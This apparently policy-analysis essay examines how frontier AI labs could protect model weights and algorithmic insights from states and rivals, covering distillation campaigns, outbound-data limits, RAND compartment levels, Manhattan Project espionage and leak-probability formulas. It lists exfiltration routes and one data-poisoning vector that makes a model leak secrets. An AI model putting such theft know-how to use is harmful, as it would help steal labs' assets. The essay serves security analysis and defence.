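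Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. It later barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Sostav's *Alibaba запретила сотрудникам пользоваться Claude*, a Russian report that draws on Reuters, said the company had still not commented publicly on the accusation.

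Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*) that Anthropic's accusation was meant to hold back China's technology. When US officials made a similar accusation against another company, Moonshot AI, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

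Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account records, and the company has an interest in the matter because its letter also asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs and restrict their access to chips. The US government has since backed the general charge. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, named Alibaba among six Chinese companies they accuse of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation". The agencies' support makes the accusation more credible, but they may have relied partly on the labs' own records.

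If the accusation is true, the campaign was cheap by the standards of espionage. At $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for output from Anthropic's Fable model, the 28.8 million answers would have cost about $1.4 million if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. That is close to the budget for RAND's OC3 class, which includes criminal groups and industrial spies, and less than a five-hundredth of the budget for a top-priority state operation.

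Distillation also gives the buyer much less than the weights would. It trains another model to imitate the original's answers to the kinds of questions that the operators asked. It doesn't reveal the original's weights or architecture, and it is a poor way to copy abilities that nobody asked about or that the public version blocks. The buyer also needs a reasonably good model to start from and the chips and engineers to train it, whereas a thief with the weights gets everything the model can do without that training.

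It is unclear how much of a model's ability distillation can transfer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes the leading Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 as not quite as capable as the best American ones. Neither source separates what these companies copied from what they worked out themselves. Distillation and theft differ less in how they affect safeguards, because whoever trains the new model decides what it will refuse to do.

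Labs can make distillation harder. Anthropic's measures include banning accounts, blocking the networks of particular organisations, and having its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full, according to Tom's Hardware. But a rival can buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations, or connect through resellers who disguise where a request comes from. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and another Chinese company, DeepSeek, sent Claude their own customers' questions, which look like ordinary use, and collected the replies.

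A model's answers can pass on part of the ability that produced them, so a lab could guard its weights perfectly and still lose some of their value for as long as it sold answers to strangers. Intelligence agencies hardly face this kind of loss. A hostile service that obtains a thousand intelligence reports learns their contents and perhaps something about their sources, but it doesn't acquire the informants or satellites that will produce the next thousand.

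### Two years against a top-priority operation

A harsher version of the pessimists' case is that nobody could protect a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years. If "protect" means an 80 percent chance of no theft over the two years, the claim is that no lab could keep its risk of theft below about 10.6 percent a year (0.894 × 0.894 is roughly 0.8).

It was plausible in 2024, and still is, that a lab cannot sell public access to a model and also keep the model secret from a determined and capable state. RAND did not believe that year that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against such a state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods, and the specialised devices that might change this still need development. A state also has several ways in, because the service runs on many machines, accepts text from strangers, and sends out so much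 data that a theft could go unnoticed.

But these points don't prove that the theft would succeed. Even after breaking into a server, a thief could be slow to get the file out through customers' answers. If the 151 million exchanges in Anthropic's September figures averaged 1,000 tokens each, the accounts received about 600 gigabytes of text in three months. If 1 percent of that had carried hidden data, they would have collected 6 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the smallest theft in the table. A state would need many more accounts, a way to read other people's traffic, or a different route for getting the file out.

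The claim is weaker for a model that the lab uses only internally, on a network like the one in the SL5 draft. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day on outgoing data would protect the full file for two years, since copying it out would take 1,000 days. But a thief who compressed the file to 4 bits per weight would need 500 days, and one who took only a quarter of the compressed model would need 125. To stop a thief from taking even that quarter within two years, the lab would have to limit outgoing data to about 171 megabytes a day.

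That is roughly 43 million tokens. Divided among 1,000 researchers, it gives each of them about two hours of reading a day, which would probably be enough. The limit would be much tighter for AI agents working outside the enclave. A single agent that received 100 tokens a second around the clock would use 8.6 million a day, so five of them would use up the allowance. It therefore matters that the draft lets a lab keep such work inside the enclave or send out only brief plans.

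A strict cap can therefore rule out a two-year theft over the network if the hardware enforcing it works as intended, but it can't rule out theft by other routes. The draft's solution for large transfers puts copies of the weights on portable media, and a spy could steal one along with the key that decrypts it. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection. Arithmetic can't settle whether a thousand specialists would find such a route within two years, and RAND's experts disagreed about it. So the claim is unproven for an isolated model, but a lab would be unwise to assume that it is false.

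### Models that stay inside the lab

Delaney and colleagues report that labs use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, and Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. A site allowed to send out 1 gigabyte a day would send out at most 42 gigabytes in six weeks, a third of the smallest theft in the table. If the lab then sold access to the model publicly, it would lose most of this protection on the first day.

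Delaney and colleagues consider an internal model "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" for outsiders to steal than a public one. They make this claim in a footnote to explain why they concentrate on other dangers, and they don't test it. The reasoning is sound if the lab keeps the model on fewer machines, away from the internet, while it is internal. But an internal model that thousands of employees use to write code on connected laptops may still be exposed to anyone who breaks into one of those laptops.

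Internal use makes the lab's task harder in some ways. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, so an intruder who gained control of one could reach these too. Some staff also use versions without the safety filters applied to the public version. A foreign state would have more reason to steal such a model than one it could pay to use.

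Labs may shift toward internal use as models become better at AI research. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hesitate to release a model that greatly speeds up their own research, because selling access would help their competitors. A lab that kept such a model to itself would avoid distillation by outsiders and could set a strict outbound limit. However, a state could then get the model only by stealing it.

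## Research methods that people can carry in their heads

A lab that protects its model weights perfectly can still lose the methods it used to make them. Algorithmic insights are stored in code, chat messages, slides, design documents and people's memories, and some can be stated in a sentence. A researcher who knows a method well enough to use it can also describe it to someone else, so in this respect these insights are more like intelligence reports than a weights file.

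To find out how such secrets leak, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten remotely. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was for each of RAND's five attacker classes. The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, 38 of which RAND had already listed for weights. The six new ones are:

- drawing secrets out of staff in friendly conversation
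- getting them from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting recording devices inside it
- reading over somebody's shoulder
- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks what it knows

The experts worried most about attacks on people. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords or former employees, because these attacks depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

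Only one of the twenty was an expert in AI research and only one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so the study is better evidence about how insights leak than about how much research would suffer if a lab tried to stop the leaks.

### What makes an insight hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, who needs access to it, where it is kept, and how much outsiders can infer from the lab's products. They apply these properties to two examples, a compact architectural idea like the transformer and a custom training pipeline, which is the software that prepares data and runs the training. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind today's language models. It compares all the words in a text at once, whereas earlier models mostly read one word at a time.

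| Property | Compact architectural idea | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A sentence or a sketch | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Most people who train the model or make it run faster | The engineers who maintain it, and others who use parts of it |
| Medium | Memory, conversation, whiteboards and code | Mostly code and internal documents |
| Observability | Partly visible in the model's answers and speed | Almost invisible from outside |

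The pipeline is easier to protect on every count, but its size protects it much less than the size of a weights file does. If it has 50,000 lines of 40 characters each, it takes up about 2 megabytes. An outbound limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would make stealing a model take decades, but a thief could send out the pipeline in five hours.

Size also helps because nobody can memorise 50,000 lines of code. A thief has to copy them, which gives the lab's monitoring software something to detect, though the software can still miss it. According to an American indictment quoted in Situational Awareness, a Google employee pasted source code into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

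A thief may not need the whole pipeline. The valuable part might be a few unusual settings, or the knowledge that an expensive approach doesn't work, and an engineer could pass on either in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't assume that its most important methods will be too detailed to memorize.

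A lab can also reveal an insight by selling a product that uses it. Rivals learned from OpenAI's o1 that a model could improve by learning to reason at length before it answered. As Brundage points out, DeepSeek described a similar approach a few months later. Security measures inside OpenAI could have hidden the details of the approach but not the fact that it worked.

### Why RAND relies on compartments

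Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central defence because a lab can't keep all its insights in one guarded place. Compartments are meant to limit what a thief gets from any one person or computer. A spy who wants a lab's ten best methods needs only one recruit if all 300 researchers know them, but needs ten if the lab divides the researchers into ten groups that each know one method.

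RAND illustrates this with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. If the lab has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

At the second of RAND's five insight security levels, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary without the recipe. At the third, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. Software logs the transfer and alerts the security team because the transfer is the first between the two groups. At the fourth, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

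At the top level, Dr Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to read technical material. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a storage device. A hacker who controlled every computer in her compartment would learn nothing about the recipe beyond that summary.

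The example shows how much work a single question could involve. But it also makes compartments look easier than they are, because Dr Chen already knows what to ask. A researcher who has never heard of a method can't notice that it would solve her problem. Brundage gives a related warning that compartments leave fewer people looking at each research problem.

Dividing information among teams also works poorly when the secret fits in a sentence. A lab can give different teams different parts of a pipeline, but it can't usefully split up an idea that short, so it can only limit how many people hear it. If the secret is that one kind of data makes training much cheaper, even a careful summary may give it away.

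An AI assistant that can search all of a lab's code might reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. Fortune (2026) describes the same risk at the CIA, where an assistant with too much information could reveal one compartment's secrets to people in another, but one with too little would be useless.

### RAND's top level

The fifth insight level is meant to stop most top-priority state operations. It adds to RAND's measures for protecting weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it would probably change how a lab operates. Staff would work on the most sensitive insights only in isolated buildings that meet the US government's standard for highly classified material. They could not work from home or discuss the insights anywhere else, even in private conversation.

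Even a cleared researcher could not belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and might face a cooling-off period when moving between them. The lab would restrict travel, especially to places where a foreign service might approach its staff. It might also require staff to live on or next to the site, which is stricter than the usual practice at intelligence agencies, where most analysts go home at night.

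The experts disagreed about the physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. Some experts from commercial cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against a state.

Each group's view could reflect what it has seen. Companies lose most of their data through ordinary hacking and carelessness, while intelligence officers know of operations like the one against the US embassy in Moscow. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the embassy a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans didn't find until 1952. Although a device like that could never collect a weights file, it could easily pick up a conversation about an architectural idea.

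Still, a state has little reason to bug a room if it can read the lab's chat messages or hire somebody who was in the meeting. Soundproofing is probably a poor use of money until the lab has closed those easier routes. After that, the intelligence officers' case for it becomes much stronger.

### Which theft is worth more

Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while the value of stolen insights depends on how far behind the thief's own methods are. Between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate continues, stealing *m* months of progress multiplies the value of the thief's chips by

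2^(m/8)

Stealing the secret would help a rival four months behind as much as having 41 percent more chips, and a rival two years behind as much as having eight times as many. A thief with no chips for training would gain nothing directly, but could sell the secret to somebody who had them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote Situational Awareness in 2024, thinks these thefts could matter as much as the theft of weights. He estimated that American labs' secrets would help China as much as having a cluster of chips at least ten times larger. At RAND's rate, a tenfold gain takes about 27 months of progress, so the estimate holds only if China's methods are more than two years behind. Aschenbrenner did expect American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also thought they were developing a breakthrough that rivals would be stuck without, which the formula doesn't account for.

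Later events give his estimate mixed support. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that the lead on at least one major advance was months rather than years. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek worked out the method independently, learned it from leaks or trained on o1's outputs. If DeepSeek worked it out independently, better secrecy would have helped OpenAI very little.

Whether stolen weights or stolen insights do more damage therefore depends on the thief. A government with few chips and engineers would gain far more from weights. A rival that already trains very large models could gain more from several years of insights than from one model that would soon be out of date.

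### Whether protecting insights is worth the cost

Brundage doubts that most algorithmic secrets are worth protecting, though he thinks some are for a time. He argues that such secrets are valuable only because they help people make better weights or use weights better, and that both require computing hardware, which governments can control more easily than ideas. He also thinks that AI research depends on conversation and quick changes of direction, so extreme secrecy could destroy the advantage it was supposed to protect.

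Aschenbrenner replies to this kind of objection that a country is better off with 90 percent of its research speed and a lead than with full speed and everything stolen. Suppose a lab working at full speed improves its methods eightfold in two years, while a rival working alone goes half as fast and improves its own 2.8-fold. If secrecy slows the lab to 90 percent of full speed, its methods improve 6.5-fold and end up 2.3 times as good as the rival's. If secrecy slows it to half speed, both finish with a 2.8-fold improvement. They would also have finished level if the lab had worked at full speed and the rival had stolen everything, but with an eightfold improvement each.

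So his argument works only if secrecy slows the lab by much less than half and stops most of the theft. Nobody has measured either for a frontier lab. Brundage mentions a 50 percent slowdown only as an example of what a company could not accept, and he says most individual measures would slow a company much less.

Aschenbrenner's best point is that, by his estimate, thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets in 2024, while probably only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a particular breakthrough. He also cites trading firms, which manage to keep their secrets even though their staff could reportedly ruin the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. This suggests that labs could keep secrets from ordinary competitors, but a trading strategy is seldom the top target of a foreign intelligence service.

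The two positions partly overlap, because a lab could restrict the details of a few important methods to a few dozen people for as long as the methods gave it an advantage, and accept that the general ideas would spread. That would probably avoid most of the problems that worry Brundage. But a state could still obtain a method by recruiting any one of those few dozen people.

### The Manhattan Project as a test

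The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a test of whether difficult research can succeed when information is compartmentalised. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, told workers only what they needed to know, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that nobody could travel between sites without his permission. In April 1943, the physicist Edward Condon resigned from the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory's early organisation, quotes his complaint that the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back".

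J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, got Groves to accept an exception. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, scientists could talk freely inside the fence, and a weekly colloquium, closed to technicians, kept them informed about one another's work. One veteran recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that hundreds of people came and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss everything there. But Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and engineering details from other sites, even though the laboratory needed this information.

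The Army guarded the outside of the laboratory much more strictly than the inside. Everyone needed a clearance, censors read private letters, and at first residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Inside, scientists were careless with documents, and night patrols collected about thirty unsecured ones a week.

The research succeeded, and the first bomb was tested in July 1945. This is evidence that research can survive strict controls around a laboratory and compartments between sites. It is little evidence about compartments inside a laboratory, because Los Alamos largely did without them. Under RAND's top security level, the live-in site would remain but the colloquium would be banned.

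The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) concludes that no German or Japanese spy got into the Manhattan Project, but that few parts of it stayed secret from the Soviet Union for long. Three Soviet spies at Los Alamos have long been known: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and the machinist David Greenglass. Historians confirmed a fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021).

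Groves's officers tapped phones and opened letters but caught nobody at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). Security officers did find suspected spies at Berkeley and Chicago, and Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes how officers identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations.

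Replacing the colloquium with stricter compartments might not have prevented the worst loss. Fuchs worked on the design of the plutonium bomb, so he would have been inside the most important compartment under any rules. Compartments would have limited what he learned about other people's work, but he could still have passed on his own.

Secrecy could also protect a fact that fit in one sentence, if few people knew it. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a nuclear reactor, and a colleague persuaded him not to publish. The result stayed secret, so German scientists had no published figure to correct their own faulty measurement of graphite, and they chose heavy water, a much harder route. Situational Awareness treats this as the mistake that doomed the German bomb. That is probably too strong, since Germany's project was also far smaller than America's.

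The Department of Energy estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, while the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes explains that the Soviets learned from espionage which approaches worked, so they could skip the American dead ends. In August 1949 they tested a bomb nearly identical to the American one, 49 months after the first American test. On the department's estimate, the gap would have been at least 61 to 67 months without the spies, so espionage cut the American lead by between a fifth and just over a quarter.

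Even with the design, the Soviet Union took four years because it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors and factories. Similarly, a country that steals algorithmic insights still needs chips to use them. But a rival lab that already had large clusters and experienced engineers could use a stolen method in its next training run, and saving 12 months would erase a 12-month lead.

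## How many people must keep the secret, and for how long

Klaus Fuchs could betray the plutonium bomb because he was one of the people who had to know how it worked. Each extra person who must know a secret could leak it, and each extra year gives all of them more time to do so. AI labs have fewer staff than intelligence agencies, and most of their secrets go out of date sooner. The shorter time probably helps them more than the smaller staff.

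### Clearances and headcounts

ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, counted 4,243,937 people who were eligible for access to classified information on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, including 1,251,958 at the Top Secret level. Those without access held jobs that might require it at short notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016) puts the total at 5.1 million in 2013, the year of Snowden's leaks.

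Newer figures cover a different group. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that about 5.5 million people were eligible in early fiscal 2026 and that 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access. Its data come from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) explains that the department's count omits the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, and includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible. The count therefore doesn't show how the government-wide total has changed since 2019.

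All these numbers are rough. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 official statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the inaccurate ones were wrong by at least half.

Most people with security clearances don't work for an intelligence agency. The Washington Post reported in 2013, using budget documents Snowden leaked, that the CIA had 21,575 employees and the American intelligence agencies together had 107,035. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock market filing, as cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Anthropic is about a quarter of the size the CIA was in 2013, but it grew more than fivefold in those 21 months.

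### Access to one particular secret

Neither total measures how many people could give away a particular secret. Need-to-know rules keep most cleared people away from any one secret, and a lab's lawyers and sales staff don't need its training methods. Neither the agencies nor the labs publish how many people can reach a given secret. ODNI sorts cleared people by level and type of employer but not by compartment, and the number of Anthropic employees who could copy its model weights can't be worked out from its headcount.

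The number of people who can access a lab's weights can be much smaller than the number it employs. Depending on how it set up its systems, a lab with 5,300 employees could have several thousand people with access or only 50, the figure in RAND's example of a strict limit.

A proper count would also include people who can access a secret without needing to know it. Snowden, for example, had worked as a systems administrator, maintaining computers that held information for other people to use. At a lab, this group includes the engineers who maintain the servers and perhaps some employees of the cloud company that owns them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that many AI techniques are useful only if they spread beyond the research team to the engineers and IT staff who apply them. That makes it harder to reduce the number of people who know a training method than the number who can copy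 the weights.

### How long the secret must last

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, limits how long US information can stay classified. Officials normally mark a document for declassification within 10 years, or within 25 if it is more sensitive. Records of lasting historical value are declassified automatically at 25 years unless an exemption applies. The identities of human sources are exempt and can stay secret for 75 years or longer, because exposure could endanger informants or their families decades later.

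Most agency secrets matter for less time than these limits suggest. The time of a raid is worthless once the raid is over, and a hacking tool may stop working once the software's maker fixes the flaw it exploits. But agencies must keep some secrets for a lifetime, while an AI model is unlikely to still be worth stealing after 25 years.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the estimate holds, a thief who steals a model four months after its release gets little that he couldn't have downloaded free. A stolen model also soon falls far behind the newest ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train the best models grows about fivefold a year, while better methods make each unit of it about three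 times as productive every year. Together, these increase effective computing power about fifteenfold a year, or almost fourfold every six months.

Four months is only a rough guide to how long a model stays valuable to a thief. The lab has to protect the model from the end of training, which can be well before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so if open models had caught up four months after release, the lab would have had to protect it for about ten months. Standard test scores may also understate how far open models trail the best closed ones in difficult work.

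The lag may be short partly because secrecy is already failing. If open developers keep up by distilling closed models or by learning leaked methods, then better protection would lengthen the lag, and a lab's secrets would be worth stealing for longer. The estimate also depends on someone continuing to release open models, which governments might prevent if the models became dangerous enough.

The argument that a lab's secrets need protecting only until rivals catch up could fail most seriously for a model that speeds up AI research. Suppose a new model triples the speed of a lab's research, and a rival four months behind needs those four months to build its own equivalent. In that time the lab makes 12 months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes four, so the lab's lead grows from four months to 12. If the rival stole the model on the first day, it would speed up too, and the gap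 would stay at four months. The theft would leave the lab's lead eight months shorter, even though the rival would have had its own equivalent only four months later. If each model also helped to build a better one, the effect could last for years after the stolen model was obsolete.

Algorithmic insights vary more than weights in how long they stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some give an advantage for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon a better method replaces the insight and how soon somebody else discovers it. No better method has replaced the transformer in the nine years since Google published it. If Google had kept it secret, the advantage would have lasted until another group thought of it, and nobody knows how long that would have taken. A lab deciding how strictly to guard a new method has to guess how soon its rivals will discover it.

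### A simple model of leaks

A formula can combine the number of people with the time. If each person who knows a secret has the same small chance of leaking it in any year, and people act independently, then

chance of no leak = exp(−N × p × t)

where *N* is the number of people, *p* the yearly leak rate per person, and *t* the time in years. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated such a rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper about whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay hidden. His figure was about 4 leaks per million people per year.

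| Hypothetical secret | People | Time | Person-years | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights under strict limits | 50 | 6 months | 25 | 0.01% |
| Training method known across a lab | 3,000 | 6 months | 1,500 | 0.6% |
| The same method with a longer shelf life | 3,000 | 3 years | 9,000 | 3.5% |
| Name of an informant | 30 | 50 years | 1,500 | 0.6% |
| Programme known across a large agency | 30,000 | 25 years | 750,000 | 95% |

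The agency-wide programme involves 500 times as many person-years as the six-month training method. It has 10 times as many people and lasts 50 times as long, so the lab's advantage here is mostly that it doesn't have to keep its secret for as long. But the agency does just as well as the lab with the informant's name, because only 30 people know it. Comparing a lab's best-kept secret with an agency's most widely shared one makes the lab's task look much easier than it is.

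### What the leak rate measures

Grimes based his leak rate on three secrets that came out: PRISM, the NSA programme for collecting data from internet companies, which Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. For each, he estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret lasted, then calculated the leak rate that would have given an even chance of exposure by then.

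Grimes used 30,000 people and six years for PRISM, which gives the rate of about 4 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives about 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest rate to be generous to the conspirators. At the FBI rate, the chance that at least one of 3,000 people would leak a training method within six months rises from 0.6 percent to 31 percent.

His data could bias the rate in either direction. They leave out conspiracies that nobody has exposed, which makes leaks look too common. But the 30,000 people he counted for PRISM were roughly the NSA's whole workforce, and most of them probably knew nothing about the program. If only 3,000 did, the leak rate per person who knew was ten times higher.

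All three cases also involved conduct that the public might consider wrong, which gave insiders a moral reason to speak. A researcher may feel no moral duty to reveal a more efficient way to train a model, but a competitor might pay a lot for it.

Grimes's rate is also for exposure to the public, whereas a spy tries to keep the theft quiet. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, at its peak, and most of the public learned that it had broken German ciphers only in 1974. At Grimes's rate, a secret with 9,000 holders would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting the 29 years from the end of the war, so its survival isn't very surprising. But John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, was passing decrypted messages to the Soviet Union at the time, so the Soviet government had the secret about three decades before most of the public did.

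A foreign intelligence service can also seek out employees who have debts, a grievance or relatives within its reach, rather than wait for a volunteer. If this raises the yearly rate to 1 in 1,000 per person, the chance of losing a secret within six months is 78 percent when 3,000 people have access and 2.5 percent when 50 do. Limiting access therefore helps greatly against recruiters, though less than this calculation suggests, because the service would concentrate its efforts on the 50.

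### Outside attacks

Hackers can steal a secret without help from anyone who knows it, so their chance of success doesn't depend directly on *N*. If *h* is the yearly rate of successful outside attacks, the formula becomes

chance of no loss = exp(−(N × p + h) × t)

The table applies it to two of the earlier examples, which had the same risk of a leak from inside.

| Yearly rate of successful outside attack | Training method: 3,000 people, 6 months | Informant's name: 30 people, 50 years |
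|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 23% | Almost 100% |

For the training method, insiders contribute 3,000 × 0.000004, or 0.012, to the yearly rate. An outside rate of 0.1, which means slightly less than a 10 percent chance of a successful attack in a given year, is about eight times as large. At that rate, the lab would gain much more by stopping hackers than by reducing the number of staff who know the method.

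A short shelf life helps against hackers as well as leaks. The lab could face an outside rate of 0.5 for six months and have the same 23 percent chance of loss as an agency that faced a rate of 0.005 for 50 years, so it could be 100 times worse at keeping hackers out and still do equally well. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *h* for either side, so we don't know whether real labs are better or worse than that. But *h* is surely higher for a model on internet-connected servers than for a name on paper in a vault.

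The formula assumes that attackers start from scratch on each secret, which makes the lab's position look better than it is. A state can attack the lab before it has chosen a model to steal. A recruited employee or hidden access to the network could then give it the current model and each later one. A state that began work only when a model was finished might get it too late, because RAND's two strongest classes of attacker take a year or more over an operation.

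A lab may also need secrecy for longer than any one model stays current. Suppose it replaces its best model every six months, and losing any of them while it was current would be a disaster. With 3,000 people and an outside rate of 0.1, the lab has a 5.4 percent chance of losing each model during its six months, and a 43 percent chance of losing at least one of ten over five years. A lab can accept the loss of an old model more easily than an agency can accept the exposure of an old informant, but it still has to defend its newest model for as long as it stays in business.

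### Whether secrets last less long than they used to

Peter Swire, a law professor who served on the panel that reviewed American surveillance after Snowden's leaks, argued in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that agencies can no longer count on keeping secrets for 25 years or more. By half-life he meant roughly the time it takes half of a group of secrets to come out. He pointed out that one person can now copy a huge collection of files, and that surveillance relies increasingly on private companies whose staff don't share the agencies' loyalties. Agencies also need computing specialists to run their systems, and he thought many such specialists were more sympathetic to leakers than traditional intelligence officers were.

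If he is right, the same change hurts agencies more than labs. If the half-life of secrets fell from 50 years to 5, the chance of an agency losing a secret it must keep for 25 years would rise from 29 to 97 percent, while the chance of a lab losing one it must keep for six months would rise from 0.7 to 6.7 percent.

However, the labs' secrets may have shorter half-lives from the start. The labs are private companies that employ many computing specialists, the kind of workforce Swire thought would make agencies leak more. He advised officials to consider, before starting a secret programme, what would happen if it appeared on the front page of a newspaper. A lab could ask a similar question before training a model, but a rival that obtained the weights would have good reason to keep that secret.

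## Staff turnover, foreign nationals and vetting

The risk that people leak a secret depends on who they are, how long they stay, and how carefully they were vetted, but the formulas for leaks treat everyone who knows it as equally likely to give it away. American intelligence agencies recruit citizens and investigate them before they start, while AI labs hire quickly, from all over the world and often from each other.

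### Staff who leave for a rival

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in the 21 months to September 2026, so at least 82 percent of its staff at that point had worked there for less than two years. A lab growing this fast must either trust people it has known only briefly or give its most important work to a small minority.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. If recruits leave at a steady rate, the labs lose about 11, 12 and 18 percent of them a year, respectively. These figures cover employees in general, so turnover among researchers could be higher or lower.

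People who leave take what they remember with them. Suppose 300 researchers know a training method, 18 percent leave each year, and the lab replaces them. After three years, about 160 former employees also know the method, and the lab can no longer watch them. Turnover matters much less for model weights, because people who leave lose access to the file.

A CIA officer who resigns may join a contractor that guards the same secrets, but a researcher who leaves OpenAI often joins a competitor. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Such moves mostly help other American companies, but they can also help a foreign state by giving it more labs to steal from. If a method spreads to four labs, and a state has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing it from each lab, the state has about a 19 percent chance each year of getting it from at least one.

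AI research grew out of universities, where scientists make their reputations by publishing and discussing their work. An AI researcher may therefore have built a career on talking about work with outsiders, which can end an intelligence officer's career. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. But some of this discussion reaches outsiders. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) recall hearing about labs' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers.

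### How many researchers come from abroad

Figures for foreign staff are hard to compare because they measure different things. "Foreign-born" includes people who have since become citizens, while "foreign national" doesn't. Some studies instead classify researchers by the country where they earned their first degree.

Harris and Harris quote an unnamed senior researcher at a leading American lab, who said that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were foreign-born and that many lab employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression. The think tank MacroPolo counted more systematically, using papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

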